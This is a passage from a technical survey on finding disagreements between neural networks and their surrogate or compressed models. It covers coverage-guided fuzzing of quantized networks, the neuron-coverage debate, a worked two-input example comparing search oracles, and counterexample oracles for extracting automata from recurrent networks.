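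TensorFuzz is the early example, and its 2018 results are now mainly of historical interest. Odena and Goodfellow trained an MNIST classifier with 32-bit numbers, then cut its weights and activations to 16 bits. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. The fuzzer added random noise to test images, changing no pixel by more than 0.4, and used only the 32-bit network's activations for coverage. It found a disagreement for 70% of the images they tried, while a random search with the same number of mutations found none.

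This is good evidence for the complete method but weaker evidence for the coverage signal. The paper describes the random search only briefly. If that search always restarted from an original image, it couldn't build one change on another as the fuzzer does. The paper plots only ten runs, so the 70% may come from a very small sample.

### DiffChaser and DFLARE

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, ran a much larger test, comparing their new tool, DFLARE, with an older one, DiffChaser, on 21 pairs of models, each a network and its compressed copy. They made some of the copies by quantization (using fewer bits per number), pruning (removing weights) or distillation (training a smaller network to imitate the original), and took the others from earlier work.

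DiffChaser is a genetic algorithm that mutates a seed into a pool of inputs, recombines them, and favours inputs for which either model gives similar scores to its top label and a lower-ranked one. It therefore searches near decision boundaries without measuring how much the two models' outputs differ.

DFLARE mutates one input at a time and needs only the models' output probabilities. While both models still choose the same label, it scores an input by

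H(x) = 1,000 × |p_f(x) − p_g(x)| + O(x)

Here p_f and p_g are the probabilities that each model assigns to its top label. O(x) is 1 if the pair of output vectors is unlike any pair seen before, and 0 otherwise. A mutant replaces the current input if its score is at least as high. The factor of 1,000 means novelty matters only when the gaps for the mutant and the current input differ by less than 0.001.

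Both tools used the same mutations: random pixel changes, two kinds of noise and three kinds of blur. Each tool ran five times, with 500 seeds drawn from the test set per run and up to 180 seconds per seed. A query in the table means running both models on one input.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model pairs | 8 | 10 | 3 |
| Seeds solved by DFLARE | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Seeds solved by DFLARE without novelty | 39–94% | 99–100% | 48–87% |
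| Seeds solved by DiffChaser | 98–99.7% | 74–99.9% | 12–21% |
| Average queries per find, DFLARE | 18–117 | 4–30 | 19–34 |
| Average queries per find, DiffChaser | 5,800–6,700 | 1,500–2,800 | 1,700–2,000 |

DFLARE's advantage over DiffChaser is weak evidence about the effect of coverage, because the two tools differ in almost everything except their mutations. Comparing DFLARE with a reduced version of itself is far more informative. Removing O(x) lowered the average success rate from 100% to 83% and raised the number of queries about 55-fold on average. Choosing mutations uniformly at random, instead of favouring those that had worked before, raised the number of queries by only 5%.

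Even this comparison removes two things at once, the preference for new outputs and the tolerance for small decreases in the gap. With O(x), the search can accept a mutant whose gap is slightly smaller than the current one if its outputs are new. Without O(x), it rejects every such mutant and can get stuck at a small local maximum. A search that accepted any decrease below 0.001, whether or not the outputs were new, might recover much of the benefit, but Tian and colleagues did not test one. They also measured novelty in the outputs, so their result doesn't show that covering hidden neurons helps.

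Novelty mattered much less on CIFAR-10. Removing it raised the number of queries nearly sevenfold for one pair of models and more than fourfold for another, but less than twofold for the other eight. Several of those eight pairs disagreed after only four or five mutations on average, so any guidance could save few queries.

The time limit can matter too. In a follow-up test on one quantized CIFAR-10 network, PlainNet-20, DFLARE succeeded on 11% of seeds within 5 seconds and 77% within 15. These figures are hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where no PlainNet-20 pair needed more than half a second on average. The follow-up may have run under slower conditions.

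Results also depend on the models. *DiverGet* (2022) compared a search tool of the same name with DiffChaser on quantized networks for hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than ordinary photographs. DiverGet found more disagreements and succeeded more often. DiffChaser found its first disagreement sooner than DiverGet on one architecture and later on the other.

### Fuzzing compared with sampling

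Tian and colleagues' results also give a rough comparison with random sampling. An 8-bit copy of LeNet-5 disagreed with the original on 5 of 10,000 MNIST test images, so drawing test images at random would take about 2,000 queries per disagreement, while DFLARE needed 117. One of the ResNet-20 copies disagreed with its original on 62 of 10,000 test images, or about one in 161, and DFLARE needed 30 queries.

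The sampled disagreements, though, occur on unaltered test images, so they count directly against fidelity. DFLARE's fuzzing finds disagreements on noisy or blurred versions of test images, and their number doesn't measure how often the two models disagree in use.

When disagreements are common, random sampling is enough to find them. In *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), an 8-bit copy of a language model with 0.6 billion parameters changed 5.0% of the answers, although accuracy fell only from 49.6% to 49.5%. Random sampling would find one of these changes in about 20 draws. A 4-bit copy changed 50.6% of the 8-bit copy's answers. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) similarly warns that converting a model to run on a phone can preserve accuracy and still flip decisions for a few percent of users. It proposes a set of probe inputs quick enough to run before every release. Early in the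 refinement loop, a small tree will often disagree with the network frequently enough for random sampling to work too.

The number of queries needed to find a disagreement can also serve as a rough measure of progress. Tian and colleagues randomly changed between 10% and 50% of the weights in three networks and ran DFLARE on each result. DFLARE needed fewer queries when they changed more weights, with a correlation of about −0.97 for each network, though each correlation is based on only five points. In a refinement loop, rising query counts would suggest that the surrogate is improving, provided the seeds and mutations stay the same. The count doesn't convert to a disagreement rate, unlike the number of random draws between disagreements.

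The search rule that works best for quantized copies may not work best for surrogates. *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (2022) found that most disagreements between a network and its quantized copy occurred on inputs where the original was uncertain. In the few exceptions, the original's top label led by more than 0.95, and all of these came from one 8-bit conversion method. A rule like DiffChaser's, which searches for uncertain inputs, suits quantized copies because quantization shifts the decision boundary slightly. A crude tree surrogate can be wrong across a broad region where the network is completely confident, and the same search would tend to move away from that region.

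### The dispute over neuron coverage

Two early papers questioned whether coverage was responsible for the faults that coverage-guided tools found. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) observed that adversarial examples are spread throughout the small cells into which these criteria divide a network's behaviour, while natural inputs are sparse. It concluded that earlier tools probably found faults because their searches targeted adversarial examples, and that these searches also happened to raise coverage. The paper described its work as a preliminary exploration.

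Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, ran a more direct test by adding a reward for higher neuron coverage to existing adversarial attacks. With higher coverage, the attacks found fewer defects and produced less natural inputs and a more biased spread of predicted labels. Since the underlying attack was the same, the experiment separates the effect of coverage from the rest of the search. But it used coverage as a second goal competing with the attack, whereas a fuzzer uses it to decide which mutants to keep. An extra goal can interfere with a gradient search, so the result doesn't prove that coverage is useless for choosing mutants.

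*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared a fuzzer, DeepHunter, with PGD. DeepHunter was less effective, according to the summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*. This supports using gradients when they are available, but it doesn't isolate the effect of coverage guidance, because PGD also replaces random mutation with gradient steps.

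Yuan and colleagues replied that the problem was the older criteria rather than the idea of coverage. They made 10,000 noisy copies of 100 CIFAR-10 images and fed them to a ResNet. The copies raised k-multisection coverage by 27 percentage points over the training data, while 10,000 different test images raised it by 8.5. A fuzzer guided by that criterion can therefore increase coverage by adding noise to a few images. NLC, by contrast, ranked the test images higher than the noisy copies.

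Kim and colleagues dispute the assumption behind this test, that noisy copies must be less diverse, because a noisy image may be a new case to a network. They also tested images that an attack had altered without changing the predicted label, a set that Yuan and colleagues had treated as weak. Out of 101 deliberately faulty networks, the altered images exposed 46 and the original test images exposed 44. This objection matters for surrogate refinement because the surrogate often goes wrong on inputs near the network's decision boundary.

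The stronger part of the reply is a fuzzing experiment. Yuan and colleagues started from 1,000 test images and changed their brightness, contrast, position, size, rotation, sharpness or style, for up to 10,000 iterations or six hours. NLC led to more misclassifications than random mutation or any of the older criteria they tried. The comparison among criteria is fair, since all of them used the same mutations and rejected images that had changed too much. The comparison with random mutation is less fair, because the random version skipped both the rejection step and the coverage check, when a better control would have skipped only the coverage check.

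Kim and colleagues nevertheless call this experiment properly designed, and their 2026 review did not rerun it. The faults counted in the experiment were misclassifications by a single network, so it does not show whether NLC would help find inputs on which a network and a surrogate differ.

The evidence against the original neuron coverage is fairly strong. Novelty in general has better support, mainly because of DFLARE's reduced version, but that evidence concerns novelty in the outputs of two very similar models.

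### How far the fuzzer gets from its seeds

A fuzzer finds disagreements near its seeds, because every mutant is a seed plus a few changes. Suppose each mutation moves a feature up or down by 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reaching a leaf 0.4 away takes at least 20 changes in the right direction. If the directions are random, the typical distance after n changes is 0.02 × √n, so reaching the leaf takes about 400 changes. Coverage guidance can reduce that number only if the intermediate points also add coverage.

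The fuzzer therefore never reaches regions far from every seed, however large the corpus grows. When the surrogate is a tree, adding one seed in each leaf largely fixes this, although some of those seeds may describe people who are very unlikely to exist.

An advantage of staying close to the seeds is that the inputs found look natural if both the seeds and the mutations do. A slightly blurred photograph, for example, is still plausible. Tian and colleagues chose their mutations partly for this reason, but they concede that the results may not follow the distribution of real data. Tabular data needs more care, because changing one feature can break its relation to the others. For example, if a mutation doubles an applicant's income but leaves the debt-to-income ratio unchanged, the new record implies that the applicant's debt has doubled too.

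The choice of mutations thus limits which disagreements the fuzzer can find. To test DFLARE on speech recognition, Tian and colleagues replaced the image changes with shifts in timing, pitch and volume. For each of 500 seeds, DFLARE found a recording that the original and compressed models transcribed differently, using an average of 6 to 8 queries per seed.

### Cost per input and searching without gradients

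Each mutant requires one forward pass through the network, one run of the surrogate and a coverage check. If the surrogate is a tree, running it takes almost no time. Dividing DFLARE's search times by its queries gives about 3 milliseconds per mutant for the pruned MNIST networks and 107 milliseconds for ResNeXt-101 on ImageNet, including the time to run both networks and the search itself. A step of gradient search takes about as much computation as three forward passes, so a fuzzer can try roughly three mutants for each gradient step if the coverage check is fast.

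Yuan and colleagues found that fuzzers using the released code for older coverage criteria spent over 80% of their time computing coverage. Plain random mutation could have tried at least five times as many inputs in the same running time. TensorFuzz's comparison with random search matched the number of mutations, not the running time, so it doesn't account for this overhead. Rewriting the criteria as matrix operations made the coverage calculation more than 100 times faster, which removes most of the overhead for simple criteria.

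Other criteria remain slow. One version of surprise coverage compares each mutant with every training input, and Yuan and colleagues' fuzzer made only a few mutations in six hours with it. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) lists sign-sign coverage, whose computation grows with the square of both the number of neurons and the number of inputs. NLC needs a million covariances for a layer of 1,000 neurons.

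The case for fuzzing is strongest when a model provides no usable gradient. Tian and colleagues point out that PyTorch can't compute gradients for integers, and that software for running compressed models on phones usually returns only the final output. Some faults also provide no gradient to follow, because there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary output is to the fault. For example, Odena and Goodfellow used TensorFuzz to find inputs that made a badly written network output "not a number", an error value for undefined calculations. TensorFuzz found such an input in all ten runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples.

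But software that doesn't expose gradients usually doesn't expose hidden activations either, which rules out most of the coverage criteria above. DFLARE avoids this problem by using output probabilities. If the network returns only labels, little of that signal remains. The analyst can still mutate inputs randomly and measure coverage of the surrogate's leaves, which requires no access to the network.

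## The four oracles worked through on one small network

This example uses a made-up network with only two inputs, so every disagreement between it and its surrogate can be worked out by hand. Because the network wasn't trained, its numbers show how each search behaves, not how often trained networks have the same weaknesses.

### The network and its two disagreement regions

The inputs x₁ and x₂ are uniform between 0 and 1. The network computes the score

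s = ReLU(x₁) + 100 × ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 0.98) − 0.5

and labels an input positive if s > 0. The surrogate is a tree with a single split, which labels an input positive if x₁ > 0.55.

The first neuron outputs x₁, because x₁ is never negative. The other neuron, which we call the corner neuron, receives z = x₂ − x₁ − 0.98. This is positive only in the triangle with vertices (0, 0.98), (0, 1) and (0.02, 1), which has area 0.02²/2 = 0.0002.

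Where the corner neuron is off, s = x₁ − 0.5. The network switches to positive at x₁ = 0.5 and the tree at x₁ = 0.55, so they disagree in a vertical band of area 0.05.

When the corner neuron is on, s = 100x₂ − 99x₁ − 98.5, which is positive if

x₂ > 0.985 + 0.99x₁

This is a smaller triangle with vertices (0, 0.985), (0, 1) and (1/66, 1). The network labels it positive and the tree labels it negative. Its area is ½ × 0.015 × 1/66 = 1/8800, or about 0.0001.

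The total error is therefore 0.0501, and the band accounts for 99.8% of it. But the score never exceeds 0.05 in the band, and it reaches 1.5 at the point (0, 1). The band therefore matters most for fidelity, and the corner for a worst-case measure like the one Wei and colleagues used.

### What each oracle finds first

**Random sampling** finds a disagreement after about 20 draws on average, and 99.8% of the time it is in the band.

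**Gradient search** climbs s inside the tree's negative leaf, where x₁ ≤ 0.55. With the corner neuron off, the gradient is (1, 0), so the search moves right to the leaf's edge, where x₁ = 0.55 and s = 0.05. With the corner neuron on, the gradient is (−99, 100), and the search climbs to (0, 1). Only one start in 2,750 lies in the triangle where the corner neuron is on. Every other start ends on the leaf's edge, because moving right takes it further from the triangle.

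**A MILP that maximizes s** returns (0, 1). Inside the leaf, z lies between −1.53 and 0.02, so only the corner neuron needs a binary variable. One linear program with the neuron off gives a maximum of 0.05, and another with it on gives 1.5. A solver that accepts any disagreement could return a point in the band instead.

With those bounds, the solution of the relaxed problem is exact, so branch and bound could finish after a single linear program. If the analyst used bounds of ±1.53, the relaxed problem would allow a score of 77 and the solver would have to branch. Tjeng and colleagues measured a similar effect on an MNIST network. When they calculated bounds over all valid images instead of the small region around each one, the average number of search nodes rose from 1.9 to 650 and the average time per image rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds, not counting about an hour spent on bounds that they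 could reuse.

There is some evidence that solvers find larger violations on trained networks too. *Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) compared the SMT solver Z3 with gradient search and random sampling on ten small networks that approximate solutions to differential equations. Z3 found the most severe violation of a physical law on seven. Its advantage was clearest on the one-layer networks, and gradient search was competitive on those with two layers.

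**Coverage-guided fuzzing** depends on the coverage signal. Suppose each mutation moves one input up or down by 0.02, and the seeds are spread evenly over the points where the two models agree. If coverage records only whether each neuron has been on, the seeds cover the first neuron immediately. The corner neuron adds no coverage until a mutant lands in its triangle. Until then the fuzzer keeps no mutants, so every mutant it tries is one mutation away from a seed. About one mutant in 95 lands in the band, where the fuzzer nearly always finds the first disagreement.

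Measuring novelty in the final score, as TensorFuzz can, doesn't solve this. While the corner neuron is off, s depends only on x₁, so a mutant that differs from its parent only in x₂ never counts as new. Odena and Goodfellow wanted new coverage to bring the fuzzer gradually closer to its goal, but here the final score doesn't reflect progress towards the corner until the neuron turns on.

The value of z does give such a sign. Suppose the fuzzer keeps a mutant whenever z rises. From a seed at (0.3, 0.5), it needs 15 steps left and 25 steps up. Each of these two moves makes up a quarter of all mutations, so the fuzzer reaches (0, 1) after about 100 mutants. From a seed to the right of the band, the fuzzer crosses the band on its way left and finds a disagreement there before it reaches (0, 1).

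Software testers are familiar with this difference. *SHIFT* (2026), a paper on generating tests for ordinary programs, uses "branch distance", which measures how close an input came to satisfying a condition in the code. A yes-or-no flag hides that distance. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) found that most flat regions in the search came from such flags and from checks for missing values. Guided search improved on random search least for the type of branch that usually involves flags.

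The same problem can affect a gradient search for coverage. The tool in *DeepXplore* picks an inactive neuron and moves the input along the gradient to raise the neuron's output. If the output is measured after the ReLU, both it and its gradient are 0 for the corner neuron almost everywhere. Using z, the value before the ReLU, avoids this because its gradient is (−1, 1) everywhere, which leads to the corner.

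### What each find does for the surrogate

Moving the tree's threshold from 0.55 to 0.5 removes the whole band and cuts the error from 0.0501 to 0.0001. One counterexample isn't enough to show that the right threshold is 0.5, but a few membership queries are. The analyst can hold x₂ at 0.5 and repeatedly halve the interval between a point the network labels negative and one it labels positive. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about 0.0005.

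If the analyst skips these queries, the position of the counterexample matters a great deal. Suppose refitting puts the threshold just below the counterexample. A random counterexample then removes half of the remaining band on average. The one that gradient search finds at x₁ = 0.55 removes almost nothing, and the next search returns nearly the same point. Gradient search does much better if it stops at the first disagreement. A run that starts to the left of the band then ends within one step of 0.5, which is almost exactly where the threshold should go.

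Repairing the corner first leaves the error at about 0.05, however well the repair works. The corner is also hard for an ordinary tree to fit, because the tree can only approximate the sloping edge with a staircase of boxes, like the one *Proper decision trees* (2025) illustrates. The smallest box around the triangle is 1/66 wide and 0.015 high, and the triangle fills half of it. Labelling the whole box positive corrects the triangle but misclassifies the other half, so the error doesn't change.

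A smaller box, covering x₁ < 0.0101 and x₂ > 0.99, removes two thirds of the corner's error. A tree that allows sloping splits could remove all of it with the test x₂ − 0.99x₁ > 0.985, though the best sloping splits are hard to find in general.

The bounding box also shows how a search for the largest gap can get stuck on a small region. After that repair, the tree labels the point near (0.005, 0.985) positive, although the network's score there is about −0.495. This gap is much larger than the 0.05 at the edge of the band, so the MILP returns to the corner. The tree would need a staircase of about 15 steps there before the largest gap fell below 0.05 and the solver moved on to the band. That order is sensible for reducing the maximum deviation, but for improving fidelity it uses about 15 rounds of repairs on 0.2% of the error.

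### Whether each oracle stops too soon

Now suppose that the analyst has moved the threshold to 0.5. Only the corner triangle is left, with an area of 1/8800.

A sampling oracle with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05 makes 3,689 draws on its first query. It misses the corner with probability

(1 − 1/8800)^3689 ≈ 0.66

so about two times in three the loop ends with a false stop, which the guarantee allows because the error is below ε. A second query in the schedule that da Silva and Yovine use would make 4,382 draws and miss the corner 61% of the time. A 95% chance of finding it takes about 26,400 draws.

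If the starts are uniform over the leaf x₁ ≤ 0.5, gradient search reaches the corner from about one start in 2,500. The others move right to x₁ = 0.5, where s = 0 and the models agree. A batch of 1,000 starts therefore misses the corner 67% of the time.

The gradient helps surprisingly little here. Random draws from the same leaf land in the disagreement triangle one time in 4,400, so following the gradient doesn't halve the number of tries, and each run of 20 steps takes about as much computation as 60 draws. Testing the leaf's four corners before starting would find the disagreement at once.

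*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) ran gradient search from 100,000 random starts on image classifiers and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. In our example, the same number of starts would produce about 40 outliers, all with a score of 1.5. The paper's result suggests that isolated high peaks may be uncommon in trained networks, although 100,000 starts could easily miss a peak with an even smaller basin.

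The MILP finds the corner by solving two linear programs over the negative leaf. With the corner neuron off, the highest score is 0, so the network and the tree agree. With it on, the highest score is 1.5, at (0, 1), where they disagree. The positive leaf needs only one more linear program, because the corner neuron can't turn on there. The lowest score is 0, on the edge at x₁ = 0.5, but the tree sends points on that edge to the negative leaf, so the positive leaf contains no disagreement.

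A fuzzer with an on/off signal may never reach the corner. With 500 random seeds, there is a 67% chance that none lies in the corner neuron's triangle or within one step of it. In that case, more running time won't help, because the fuzzer keeps no mutants to build on. A fuzzer guided by z still needs only about 100 mutants from (0.3, 0.5) to reach the corner.

Turning the neuron on is not enough to find the disagreement, though. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) combines both approaches. Its tool picks the stored input with the highest z for an inactive neuron, then uses a linear program to find the nearest input that turns the neuron on. If distance is the larger of the two coordinate changes, the nearest such input to (0.3, 0.5) is (0, 0.98). This input completes neuron coverage, but z is exactly 0 and s is −0.5, so the network and the tree agree.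 To find the disagreement, the linear program would have to maximize s.

### Which features of the example favour which oracle

| Oracle | First find with the threshold at 0.55 | Error after repairing that region | Search for the corner with the threshold at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Band, 99.8% of the time | 0.0001 | 3,689 draws miss it 66% of the time |
| Gradient search | Edge of the band, s = 0.05 | 0.0001 | One start in 2,500 reaches it |
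| MILP maximizing s | Corner, s = 1.5 | 0.05 | Two linear programs find it |
| Fuzzing, on/off signal | Band, nearly always | 0.0001 | No guidance until a mutant hits an area of 0.0002 |
| Fuzzing, guided by z | Corner, from a seed well to the left of the band | 0.05 | About 100 mutants from (0.3, 0.5) |

The errors in the table assume an exact repair, which for the corner requires a sloping split.

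Having one deciding neuron favours the MILP most, because each additional undecided neuron can double the number of linear programs. Shallowness alone doesn't make the problem easy. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) proves that a closely related problem is NP-hard even for networks with one layer and one output. The single neuron also favours the fuzzer guided by z, which has only one neuron to follow. With 300 neurons, the fuzzer would have to choose among 300 values, and most of them might not help the search.

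The weight of 100 creates a high peak with a tiny basin, which makes gradient search look worse than it might on a trained network. When Zhou and colleagues planted counterexamples in trained networks, they found that a large margin between the wrong label and the right one made the points easier for attacks to find, so they aimed for a margin of only 0.01. A disagreement as strong as the one at (0, 1) would probably have a wider basin in a trained network.

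Sampling, fuzzing and testing the leaf's corners all benefit from the network having only two inputs. If it had 98 more inputs that didn't affect its output, the disagreement regions would keep the same probability, so sampling would work just as well. But most mutations would change an irrelevant input, and the climb from (0.3, 0.5) would take about 5,000 mutants instead of 100. The leaf would also have 2^100 corners to test. Sampling becomes less effective when a disagreement depends on many inputs at once. If five inputs each had to fall within a particular 1.5% of their range, a random sample would have less than a one in a billion chance of finding the disagreement.

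The uniform distribution favours the MILP because it makes inputs near (0, 1) as likely as those in any other region of the same size. In real data, a very low x₁ might almost never occur with a very high x₂. The MILP would still return (0, 1) first, and repairing it would improve fidelity even less. The uniform distribution also helps sampling search for the maximum deviation, because samples can come from any part of the square. If real inputs never fell in that corner, sampling from them would never find the maximum.

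## Oracle comparisons in extracting automata from sequence models

Researchers extracting automata from networks that process strings have swapped one oracle for another inside a working refinement loop. Gradient search is poorly suited to strings, so the main comparisons are between random sampling and two oracles designed for automata. State abstraction uses the network's hidden states to search for counterexamples, and conformance testing builds test words from the surrogate's structure.

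### How L* builds an automaton

L*, which Angluin published in 1987, infers the states of an automaton by querying the network for the labels of words. It keeps a table whose rows are prefixes and whose columns are suffixes, and each cell records whether the network accepts the prefix followed by the suffix. Two prefixes with different rows must lead to different states, because there is a suffix after which the network accepts one and rejects the other. L* adds prefixes until extending any of them by one symbol produces no new row. It then turns each distinct row into a state and submits the automaton to the oracle. If the oracle returns a counterexample, L* adds one of the counterexample's suffixes as a column, which reveals at least one more state.

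Take a network that accepts balanced parentheses. At first the only column is the empty suffix. The network accepts the empty word and rejects both "(" and ")", so L* gives those two words the same state. From that state, reading ")" leads back to the accepting state, because the network accepts "()". The automaton therefore accepts "))" as well, and the oracle can return "))" as a counterexample. L* adds the suffix ")" to the table:

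| Prefix | Followed by nothing | Followed by ")" |
|---|---|---|
| Empty word | accept | reject |
| "(" | reject | accept |
| ")" | reject | reject |

The new automaton has three states and handles parentheses nested one level deep. The prefix "((" has the same row as ")", so both lead to the state from which the automaton accepts nothing. It therefore rejects "(())", which is the next counterexample. Each further level of nesting requires one more counterexample and one more state, so an automaton that handles eight levels has ten states.

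### State abstraction

After each symbol, a recurrent network stores what it has read in a hidden state, a list of perhaps hundreds of numbers. The oracle that Weiss and colleagues built divides the space of hidden states into regions and treats each region as one state of a second, rough automaton. It then compares this rough automaton with the one from L*:

1. Run the network and the L* automaton on words in order of length, and note which region and which automaton state each word reaches.
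2. If the two models label a word differently, return that word.
3. If words u and v reach the same region but different automaton states, find a suffix s after which the automaton gives them different labels. Run the network on us and vs.
4. If the automaton got either label wrong, return that word. If it got both right, the region mixes hidden states that behave differently, so split the region and start again.
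5. If no conflict remains, accept the automaton.

The first split cuts the space along up to ten dimensions and can create 1,024 regions, while each later split adds one. Weiss and colleagues added this aggressive first split because without it the search tended to accept tiny automata. They draw the later boundaries with a support vector machine, a classifier that can separate points with a curved surface. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud use hyperplanes, which are flat, instead.

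The search explores from only one hidden state in each region. If another hidden state in that region would behave differently several symbols later, the search may never find the difference, and the loop then stops while the automaton still disagrees with the network.

Older extraction methods fixed the regions before they began and used the rough automaton as the surrogate. Weiss and colleagues tried this by cutting every dimension of the hidden state in half. The method often produced more than 60,000 states and still hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds. On the same networks, their own loop returned small, accurate automata within 30 seconds. They also found that the rough automaton often modelled the network less accurately than the L* automaton did, so it is more useful as a source of counterexamples than as a surrogate.

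### Abstraction against random sampling on balanced parentheses

The paper's main comparison of oracles uses two recurrent networks, a GRU and an LSTM, trained on balanced parentheses mixed with the letters a to z. Each had learned to label about 44,700 training words perfectly, with parentheses nested up to 11 levels deep. Weiss and colleagues ran L* on each network for 400 seconds, once with state abstraction and once with a random sampler that tried up to 1,000 words of each length, shortest first. Both oracles had the same two example words to check at every query.

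| Network | Oracle | Agreement on training words | Nesting depth reached | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | State abstraction | 99.98% | 8 | 10 |
| GRU | Random sampling | 87.12% | 2 | 2 |
| LSTM | State abstraction | 99.98% | 8 | 9 |
| LSTM | Random sampling | 94.19% | 3 | 3 |

State abstraction took about 51 seconds in total to find its ten counterexamples for the GRU. Most contained only nested parentheses, such as "((()))". The last counterexample the sampler found for the LSTM took 231 seconds and was 24 symbols long, with 18 irrelevant letters around three pairs of parentheses.

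The sampler did badly because it drew every symbol with equal probability. Only one four-symbol word in 614,656 is "(())". Longer words have more places to put the parentheses, but even at 24 symbols, only about one word in 13,600 is "((()))" with letters scattered through it.

A different sampling distribution would have changed the result. The GRU automaton from the random sampler disagreed with the network on 12.9% of the training words, so an oracle that sampled from the training set would have needed only about eight draws to find the next counterexample, or about 17 for the LSTM. The experiment shows that state abstraction beats uniform sampling on a language where uniform words are nearly always unbalanced, but not that it beats sampling from realistic inputs, at least until the surrogate is already accurate. At 99.98% agreement, only about one training word in 5,000 is a counterexample.

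The choice of oracle hardly mattered on easier languages. Researchers often test extraction on the Tomita grammars, seven small languages of 0s and 1s that each need at most five states. In an extended version of the paper, Weiss and colleagues report that random sampling alone, with up to 1,000 words per query, recovered all seven. It took about ten seconds per grammar, while state abstraction took less than one second. Sampling alone also worked for many of the larger random languages they tried.

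The search on the GRU found an error that the sampler missed. Its ninth counterexample was an unbalanced word that the network accepted, although it had made no mistakes on its training set. The next automaton correctly copied this error, so it no longer described balanced parentheses to any fixed depth.

### The cost of a long counterexample

Drawing realistic words brings its own problem, because realistic words can be long. The balanced-parentheses training words ran to more than 70 symbols.

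The extended paper tests how a long counterexample affects L*. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU to predict the next symbol in words with three kinds of bracket, then counted a word as accepted if the GRU gave each of its symbols, and the end of the word, a probability of at least 0.01. They ran L* for 400 seconds with each of three sources of counterexamples.

- **Words up to 100 symbols long, sampled from the network's own predictions.** The oracle found a counterexample in under a second. It was 57 symbols long, and L* was still working on it when the time ran out.
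- **Words of at most 10 symbols from the same source.** L* produced 23 automata. The last one accepted "]]]}", which the network rejects.
- **State abstraction.** After 128 seconds, L* had a 26-state automaton that handled many combinations of brackets up to three levels deep. The next counterexample, "[([])]", led to an automaton with 47 states, some of which reproduced the network's mistakes.

Weiss and colleagues suggest that the 57-symbol word may have exposed L* to many of the network's irregularities at once, and L* needs extra states to represent each one. A simple compromise would be to test the training words from shortest to longest. This would use realistic inputs and still return short counterexamples, though nobody tried it in these experiments.

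### A false stop that sampling would have caught

State abstraction can also do worse than sampling. The two-state automaton that Weiss and colleagues accepted too early came from an LSTM trained on a five-state language with three symbols. They report only the average agreement on the training words for the three networks in that group, 91.06%. If the other two automata matched their networks perfectly, the two-state automaton agreed with its network on only about 73% of the words.

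On random words of ten symbols, the same calculation gives a disagreement rate of about 21%. Running the network on twenty such words would have exposed the error with 99% probability and taken almost no time. Weiss and colleagues proposed using a finer first split when sampling shows that the automaton is too simple.

In the extended paper, Weiss and colleagues added a sampling check for these small languages. Before state abstraction accepted an automaton, the oracle tried 100 random words of up to ten symbols. Every network with perfect test accuracy then yielded an automaton that matched it on all the evaluation words. When they removed both the random words and the aggressive first split, the loop usually accepted the first automaton L* proposed, and accuracy fell sharply. Because they removed the two safeguards together, the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed.

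The two oracles complement each other because they miss different disagreements. State abstraction can miss a common disagreement if its regions are too coarse, but it can reach words that a sampler would almost never draw. The final sampling check also bounds the disagreement rate, but 100 draws without a disagreement rule out only rates above about 3% with 95% confidence.

### Conformance testing

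Conformance testing comes from software engineering, where testers use it to check a program against a specification in the form of an automaton. In an extraction loop, the surrogate plays the part of the specification. Each test word has three parts:

- an access word, which takes the surrogate to a chosen state;
- a middle part, which explores from there;
- a suffix that helps to tell the surrogate's states apart.

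Suppose the surrogate handles parentheses nested two levels deep. It has four states, which it reaches with the empty word, "(", "((" and ")". The suffixes in L*'s table are the empty word, ")" and "))". Joining the access word "((", the middle part "()" and the suffix "))" gives "((()))", the next counterexample.

With 28 symbols, there are 9,756 ways to combine one of the four access words, a middle part of at most two symbols and one of the three suffixes. An oracle that tries them all is certain to find "((()))". A sampler that draws six-symbol words uniformly would need about 482 million draws on average to find it.

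If the network behaves like an automaton with at most k more states than the surrogate, trying every combination with middle parts of up to k + 1 symbols is also guaranteed to reveal any difference between them. The number of tests grows quickly with k. In the example, allowing for two extra states instead of one raises it from 9,756 to 273,180. Testers rarely know a suitable k for a trained network, and no such k would exist for a network that tracks nesting to any depth. They therefore often choose the middle parts at random and give up the guarantee.

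Like leaf coverage for a tree, and unlike neuron coverage, conformance testing covers the surrogate and needs only the network's labels. But it depends on the surrogate having some structure to cover. If the first automaton for a network that recognizes email addresses has a single rejecting state, the only access word is the empty word, so the tests are just short words. Fewer than one in 40 million seven-symbol words is a valid address, so conformance testing would need a supplied example, as the other oracles did.

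Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, argues that the oracle largely determines the outcome of an extraction. Different query-based learning algorithms learn the same automaton if the oracle finds every counterexample. He and his colleagues compared conformance testing with the method of Weiss and colleagues and with random sampling with a statistical guarantee, using recurrent networks trained on the Tomita grammars and on balanced parentheses. Conformance testing found counterexamples to automata that the other methods had produced, and the resulting automata modelled the networks more accurately.

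Conformance testing found these errors without reading any hidden states, so access to the network's internals doesn't guarantee a stronger oracle than access to labels alone. But a single counterexample is limited evidence about fidelity, because the surrogate and the network may disagree on almost no realistic words.

### The learning algorithm and the TAYSIR competition

In 2023, the TAYSIR competition asked entrants to extract simple models from recurrent networks and transformers. One track used networks that accept or reject words, and the other used networks that estimate probabilities. Muškardin reports that his team won with the conformance-testing approach. The win is evidence for the method as a whole but not for the oracle alone, because competition entries differ in many other ways.

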